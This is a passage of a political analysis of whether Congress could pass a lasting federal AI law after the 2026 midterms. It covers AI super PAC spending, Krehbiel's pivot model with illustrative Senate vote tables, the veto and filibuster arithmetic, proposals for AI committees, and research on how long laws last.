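| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Republican |

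The industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. Stan put the spending there at $4.8 million, from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future, while White counted nearly $4.1 million. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Evans, who led the Ratepayer Protection Act through the House, lost his seat in Colorado after Public First spent against him.

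### What the results show

Public First's description of the election as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" is stronger than the table supports. The Democrat won eight of the nine races, whichever AI group spent there. Public First's candidate lost in Alabama, where it had backed a Republican, and its side won in Colorado, where it had opposed one. Democrats also won the three competitive races on White's list that had crypto money but no AI money. Democrats took both chambers that year, so a group that backed Republicans in close races was going to lose most of them.

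Voters may still have punished candidates for AI money. Local votes against data centers suggest that the subject was unpopular, and Andrews evidently thought the attack would work. Testing this would require comparing the results of Republicans who received AI money with those of similar Republicans in similar states who did not. Nine races are too few for that, and the networks did not choose their candidates at random.

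The industry's claims of success are just as weak. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. Public First had won every race except Bores's. A super PAC can produce such a record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. If it spent $100,000 on each of 18 sure winners and $5 million on each of two close races that it lost, it would have a 90 percent win rate even though about 85 percent of its money went to the races it lost.

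Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, claimed a win rate of about 92 percent. White found that it had won 74 of 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. According to *Election results*, White's election-night count, crypto and AI super PACs together got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but 28 percent of their money backed the losing side.

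AI super PACs mostly avoided close general elections. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

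Spending on safe seats can still be rational. A member who wins by 30 points has the same vote in Congress as one who wins by one, and may serve long enough to chair a committee. A donation to that safe member buys goodwill and perhaps a meeting, which may be worth more to an AI company than one extra seat for either party. If so, the money's influence would appear in which bills get a markup and how their preemption clauses are worded, not in election results. Neither network has published anything that would let an outsider measure that influence.

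## Whether a federal AI law could pass and last

Campaign money and advocacy can change who sits in Congress and what members want, but not the number of votes a bill needs. Congress may pass nothing even if most members favor AI regulation, or even the same bill. A law that passes can still fail if a later Congress repeals it or a president declines to enforce it.

### Krehbiel's pivots

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why Congress often leaves a policy alone when most members want to change it. Applied to AI, his model works like this:

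1. Line up the 100 senators by how much AI regulation they want, with those who want the most on the left.
2. A bill would move policy from its present point on the line to a new one. Each senator votes for whichever point is closer to the one they prefer.
3. A bill for more regulation collects votes from the left. It needs 60 to end debate, so the 60th senator from the left decides whether it passes. Krehbiel called this senator the filibuster pivot.
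4. If the president vetoes the bill, it needs 67 votes, and the decision moves to the 67th senator from the left, the veto pivot.
5. A bill for less regulation collects votes from the right, and its 60th vote comes from the 41st senator from the left.

Suppose senators are ranked from most to least supportive of regulation, present policy lies between what the 41st and 67th want, and the president opposes more regulation. A bill for more regulation would lose the 67th senator and everyone ranked after, a total of 34 senators, which is enough to sustain a veto. A bill for less regulation would lose the 41st senator and everyone ranked before, and those 41 can block cloture. Krehbiel called the range between the two senators' positions the gridlock interval, because no policy inside it can change.

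The model explains why Congress stalls even when one party controls the House, the Senate and the White House, and why most laws pass with votes from both parties. Krehbiel compared it with the record since the Second World War and found that Congress passed fewer major laws when the interval had widened. But the model assumes that party leaders have no power of their own and that one line can describe the whole disagreement, and neither assumption fits AI well.

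### An illustration with 100 senators

Suppose senators must choose among a federal law that sets minimum rules and lets states go further, a federal law that bars states from going further, and no new federal law, which would leave state laws as they are.

| Senators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Floor | No law | Ceiling |
| 42 | Ceiling | No law | Floor |
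| 13 | Floor | Ceiling | No law |

The 45 want strong rules and would rather keep state laws than trade them away. The 42 want one national rulebook and see a floor as an extra burden on companies. The 13 want Congress to act and would accept either version.

The floor beats having no law by 58 votes to 42, and the ceiling does so by 55 to 45. Neither reaches 60 votes, so the Senate passes no law, even though every senator's first choice is a federal law of some sort.

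These rankings do not fit on Krehbiel's single line. If three options lie on a line, the middle one cannot be anyone's last choice, because every senator is closer to it than to one of the ends. In this example, each option is some group's last choice. A senator's general taste for regulation alone therefore does not predict their vote, which also depends on how much they value state power.

The 42 disliked a floor because it would give companies new duties, but it would add few duties if several states had already passed much stricter laws. It might also bring companies something useful, such as a federal test whose results the states agree to accept. If all 42 then preferred a floor to no law, the floor would win 100–0, though it would need only two of them to reach 60. The ceiling would gain no votes, because the 45 would lose more from it when state laws are stricter.

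The 42 might react differently, because stricter state laws also make a federal ceiling more valuable to them. They may refuse a floor, since Congress seldom returns soon to a subject it has just dealt with and they would lose their best chance of getting a ceiling.

If courts struck down the state laws instead, the ceiling would have a better chance of passing. The 45 would have no state laws left to protect and might accept a ceiling that included real duties. The task force that Trump set up in December 2025 to sue states could bring this about if it won.

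### Adding the veto

Suppose the president ranks the options as the 42 do. He would sign a ceiling and veto a floor.

| Bill | Votes at the start | Converts needed to reach 60 | Converts needed to reach 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 58 | 2 of the 42 | 9 of the 42 |
| Ceiling | 55 | 5 of the 45 | 12 of the 45 |

The floor has more support than the ceiling, but it needs nine more senators to override the president's veto, while the ceiling needs only five more because the president would sign it. A president can therefore make the less popular bill easier to enact without persuading any senator that it is better.

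### The seats in the 120th Congress

When the 120th Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44 (AFP, *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority*, 2026). By November 22, they had won at least 258 House seats, their best result in decades (Associated Press, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

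| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 32 of 177 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 |

Four Republican votes may be hard to find. The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, quoted in Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026), thinks Lisa Murkowski of Alaska is almost the only plausible Republican vote on most bills. AI could be an exception, because some Republican senators have already sponsored AI bills with Democrats. Josh Hawley wants mandatory testing and opposed blocking state laws, so he is the most likely to vote for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Todd Young wants a uniform national standard, and Jim Banks has focused on chips and on letting companies cooperate. A bill that pleased all three would have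 to be very different from the one most Democrats want.

Shakeel Hashim is more optimistic. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), written the morning after the election, he predicted that within the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argued that Republicans' heavy defeat would embolden them to defy Trump, and that members would be less afraid of industry super PACs.

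In January 2026, when Republicans held more House seats, only 35 of them voted to override Trump's veto of a bill to help finance a water pipeline in Colorado. The attempt failed 248–177, although both chambers had passed the bill without a recorded vote. Thirty-five Republican votes would be enough in the next House, but Republicans who risk a fight with Trump often represent competitive districts, and the party has just lost many of those. Because broad support for a bill can shrink once a president objects, the 417–3 House vote for the Ratepayer Protection Act is weak evidence that the House would override a veto on AI.

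Democrats also have to vote together. The 56 will include senators who want to pause advanced AI and others who want a light federal standard soon. If three of them opposed a bill as too weak or too strong, its sponsors would need seven Republican votes to reach 60.

### What Trump might sign

Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majorities (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). In September he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for the opposition to AI and data centers (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). But the day before, he had acknowledged that AI needs some regulation, while worrying about losing ground to China (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

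The administration's requests to Congress are a better guide to what the president would sign than his posts. In March 2026 the White House asked for a national standard that would override state laws on AI development, so he would probably sign a law that did this and imposed modest duties. His September accord with the companies suggests he might also accept a law requiring audits and internal controls. Nothing he has said suggests he would sign a federal minimum that let states set stricter rules.

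Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed this constraint in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). Because any bill must survive a veto, he saw a chance for light-touch rules that address the main worries without holding back innovation. Hashim thought Trump might sign something much stronger, because Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers who led him to a loss, and because companies will soften their opposition before a possible Democratic presidency.

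Both predictions rest on guesses about Trump, and they overlook a way to put pressure on him. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal platforms' legal immunity under Section 230. The House overrode him 322–87 and the Senate 81–13. Republicans who would not have defied him over technology policy did so to pass a defense bill. Democrats will lead the committees that write the next one, so they could attach AI testing provisions to it. Republicans could still filibuster, but that would hold up military policy.

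Some Democrats may prefer to wait for 2029, when a Democratic president could sign a stronger law. Lori Trahan (2026) disagrees in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, arguing that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. Companies also have a reason to hurry, since a ceiling signed by Trump may be the mildest law they can get. Both sides have a reason to accept terms they would have refused a year ago if Democrats fear an AI accident before 2029 and companies fear a Democratic president taking office that year.

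### Why ending the filibuster would change little

Senate Democrats could try to abolish the filibuster's 60-vote requirement by a simple majority vote, a move known as the nuclear option. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to end the filibuster, challenged Chuck Schumer for the party leadership and lost on December 1. According to *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026), Schumer has not committed either way, so the rule stays for now. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reported that Democrats remain divided over changing it.

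Democrats' House majority is big enough to pass quite liberal bills, but Senate Republicans can block them with the filibuster (Phillips, 2026, *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*). Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators even without the filibuster, so abolishing it would help only a bill that Trump would sign and 41 senators would block. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) concluded that even the most sweeping of five reforms under discussion might have no effect until 2029.

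Without the filibuster, a simple Senate majority could pass a national AI standard that Trump and Democratic leaders agreed on, even if many Republican senators disliked it. Bernstein expects the filibuster to end if Democrats win the presidency in 2028, so a law that Congress passes in 2027 with 60 Senate votes could be repealed with 51 a few years later.

### Leaders who never call a vote

Two technology bills had enough support to pass but stalled because leaders in the House did not schedule them.

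The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have set national limits on what companies do with personal data. It would have overridden most state privacy laws, with some exceptions, and let individuals sue. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 in July 2022. Both votes against it came from California Democrats, whose state had the strictest privacy law in the country. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and it never reached the House floor. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

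Several of those conditions will recur in January. Cantwell is in line to chair the committee again, and her October principles for AI give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker, and Schumer both come from New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect on January 1. Neither has promised to protect that law unconditionally, and Jeffries has praised Trahan's work. But if Jeffries let Congress override his own state's law, he would face the objections that Pelosi raised.

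The Kids Online Safety Act met a different obstacle in concerns about free speech. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, in a package with a children's privacy bill. Some conservatives feared that platforms would respond by suppressing their views, and some civil liberties and gay rights groups feared that platforms would remove material that helps young people. A House committee approved an amended version, but Speaker Mike Johnson, who also had concerns about free speech, did not bring it to the floor.

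Krehbiel's model cannot explain these outcomes because, under it, any bill with enough votes passes. Johnson will no longer control the House floor, so some AI bills he would have blocked may now get a vote. The privacy bill is the more worrying precedent because its own party's Speaker stopped it over preemption.

### A select committee, a joint committee or a caucus

Democrats also disagree about who should write an AI bill, because several committees share responsibility for the subject. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) described a debate among Senate Democrats over the quickest way to establish guardrails.

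| Proposal | Main supporters | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee | Ben Ray Luján, John Hickenlooper | Hold hearings and investigate; write bills only if the Senate gives it that power |
| Joint committee of both chambers | Van Hollen, Elissa Slotkin | Give the House and Senate one set of hearings and expert staff; most joint committees cannot send bills to the floor |
| Existing committees | Schumer | Write bills at once, though each committee covers only part of the subject |
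| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | George Whitesides, Don Beyer, Nathaniel Moran | Recruit supporters in both parties; it cannot hold markups or issue subpoenas |

In September, Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper took up the idea in a letter to the two candidates for leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a committee that would complement the existing ones and have "the power and resources" to keep pace with AI. He also wrote that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election.

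Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee. He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which once gave Congress its own scientific advice, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January. Schumer won, so the existing committees are the most likely place to start. Their chairs may also be reluctant to give up a subject that has suddenly become important.

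Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee on AI safety modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Newsweek reported. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created that committee with nine members from each chamber, no more than five from one party. Unusually for a joint committee, it could send bills to the floor of both chambers. The law also required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear technology, to keep the committee fully and currently informed. Members served for years, learned the subject and had access to secrets their colleagues lacked, so Congress usually followed their advice.

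The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was influential, but its members came to see themselves as champions of nuclear power, and critics complained that it promoted the industry whose safety it was supposed to oversee. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate safety regulation from promotion, and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

The atomic committee lasted 31 years, which makes it a good precedent for steady attention to a dangerous technology. The comparison with AI is weaker on control. In 1946 the federal government owned the country's nuclear material, so a committee that could question one agency knew most of what was happening. Private companies build AI, so a joint committee would learn about their models only if a law like the FRONTIER Act required the companies to report.

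Democrats can investigate without passing a law, since subpoenas need neither 60 senators nor the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what members plan. On November 23 Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and of what he called a corrupt abuse of power by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Investigations could produce the evidence that a good bill needs, but they could also turn AI into another fight between Democrats and Trump, which would make it harder to find four Republican senators to support a bill.

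### What research says about how long laws last

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan measured how long major laws passed since the 1950s went before Congress significantly amended them. Congress amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government or by divisive votes, or if they were long and complicated.

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked spending on every federal domestic program that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. Many did not survive, contrary to the common belief that government programs never die. Programs were more likely to end or shrink as the party balance in Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created them.

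An AI law passed in 2027 would start with several of these disadvantages. It would pass under divided government, it would probably run to hundreds of pages, and control of Congress could change in 2028. A wide bipartisan vote would help, but Congress might have to remove everything controversial to get one. Amendments are less worrying for AI than for most subjects, because a law written for the models of 2027 will need updating, and one left unchanged for 20 years could be a failure. But opponents could use those amendments to remove the law's duties.

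Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) asks why some reforms withstand this and others unravel. Patashnik used case studies of reforms that had passed with broad support:

- The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates. Congress kept its power to grant new ones, and lobbyists gradually won many back.
- The 1996 farm law was meant to wean farmers off subsidies. When crop prices fell, Congress sent emergency payments, and by 2002 it had restored subsidies tied to prices.
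- Airline deregulation in 1978 lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, new airlines entered the market, and the old ones reorganized their routes around competition.

Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it changes who has power and gives people a reason to invest in the new arrangement. The vote total at passage does neither. On this account, an AI law would last longer if it created auditors, insurers and safety staff whose work depended on it, and if companies built their development schedules around its tests. Firms that had paid to comply would also have a reason to oppose repeal, because it would help rivals that had not.

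In Bruce Yandle's theory, the "bootleggers" who profit from a law help it last, but they may not make it any better. An auditor whose income depends on a few large laboratories may be slow to criticize them, and companies that like a rule because it keeps rivals out will defend its worst features.

### An order that vanished and a law nobody enforced

Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, lasted less than 15 months. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which he could do without 60 votes in the Senate or a majority in the House.

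Part of the program survived. The AI Safety Institute had hired staff and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it running. This supports Patashnik's view only weakly, since the institute lost much of its original purpose and may have survived because Trump's officials found it useful.

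Unlike Biden's order, the TikTok law had the backing of Congress and the Supreme Court. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business by January 19, 2025, or TikTok would lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The House passed the package containing the law 360–58 and the Senate 79–18, both well above two-thirds. The package also included foreign aid, so the totals overstate support for the TikTok section, but the House had already passed a similar bill on its own by 352–65. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline.

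On January 20 Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the delay several times, until a deal to transfer control of the American business closed in January 2026. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, under conditions that Trump had not met. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and letters from the attorney general assured technology companies that they faced no liability for continuing to serve TikTok.

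Congress can pass a law over a president's veto, but it cannot make him enforce it. Overriding a veto would be the hardest way to pass an AI law in 2027 or 2028, and it would leave enforcement to the administration that had tried to stop the law.

### Design choices that affect whether a law lasts

A sunset date helps the side that would rather see a provision expire. Congress passed the federal assault weapons ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and it ended in 2004 because its supporters could not pass a renewal. If an AI law's safety duties have an end date, companies only have to wait. If its override of state laws expires, states regain their power, and companies have to return to Congress and offer something for a renewal. A bill with permanent duties and a temporary override would therefore last better than the reverse. Hawley's testing bill, S.2938, would expire after seven years,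 so its opponents would not need to pass a repeal.

Companies would value a federal ceiling, so their lobbyists would help protect the law from repeal. But if a president stopped enforcing it, as happened with the TikTok law, companies would have neither federal nor state duties. With a floor, the states' laws would still apply. Supporters could get both advantages from a ceiling that holds only while the federal government enforces the law, for example by letting state rules return if the responsible agency missed its deadlines. An office independent of the president would have to decide whether that had happened, because otherwise the administration would be judging itself.

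Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected that the midterms could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws. A federal floor or a narrow ceiling would produce that outcome.

The FRONTIER Act would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Many Democrats would hesitate to let Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suspend AI models while their colleagues investigate him. Congress's usual solution was an independent commission with members from both parties, but Trump removed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, so independence now offers less protection. The Energy Department or an intelligence agency could test models in secret, but Congress would find it harder to check their work. A hostile president could weaken any agency, but doing so quietly would be harder if the agency had career experts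 and a clear legal duty to publish its results.

A law can have no effect if Congress doesn't fund it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Van Hollen wants to revive, closed in 1995 because a new Republican majority stopped paying for it. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it. An AI testing office that depended on yearly appropriations could close the same way, without any vote on AI safety.

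Fees paid by the regulated companies are one alternative. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration fees that help fund its reviews of new medicines. The program expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time, because companies want quick decisions and the agency needs the money. AI developers might likewise defend a testing office if they needed its report before they could sell a model. Critics of the drug program say it makes the agency too attentive to the companies that pay it, and that risk would be greater with only a handful of frontier developers.

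State enforcement is the strongest protection against the fate of the TikTok law. If state attorneys general can sue under a federal statute, a president who dislikes it cannot suspend enforcement alone, and companies have to plan for 50 possible enforcers. Republicans may object that Democratic attorneys general would use the power against firms they dislike, and companies would lose some of the uniformity they wanted from a national standard. Congress could preserve some of that uniformity by sending all such cases to one federal court, which would give companies a single reading of the law.

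The FRONTIER Act's pause on state cases would weaken this protection, because an administration could file its own case and then leave it idle. Congress could prevent this by letting the state's case resume after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless a court had reached a judgment.
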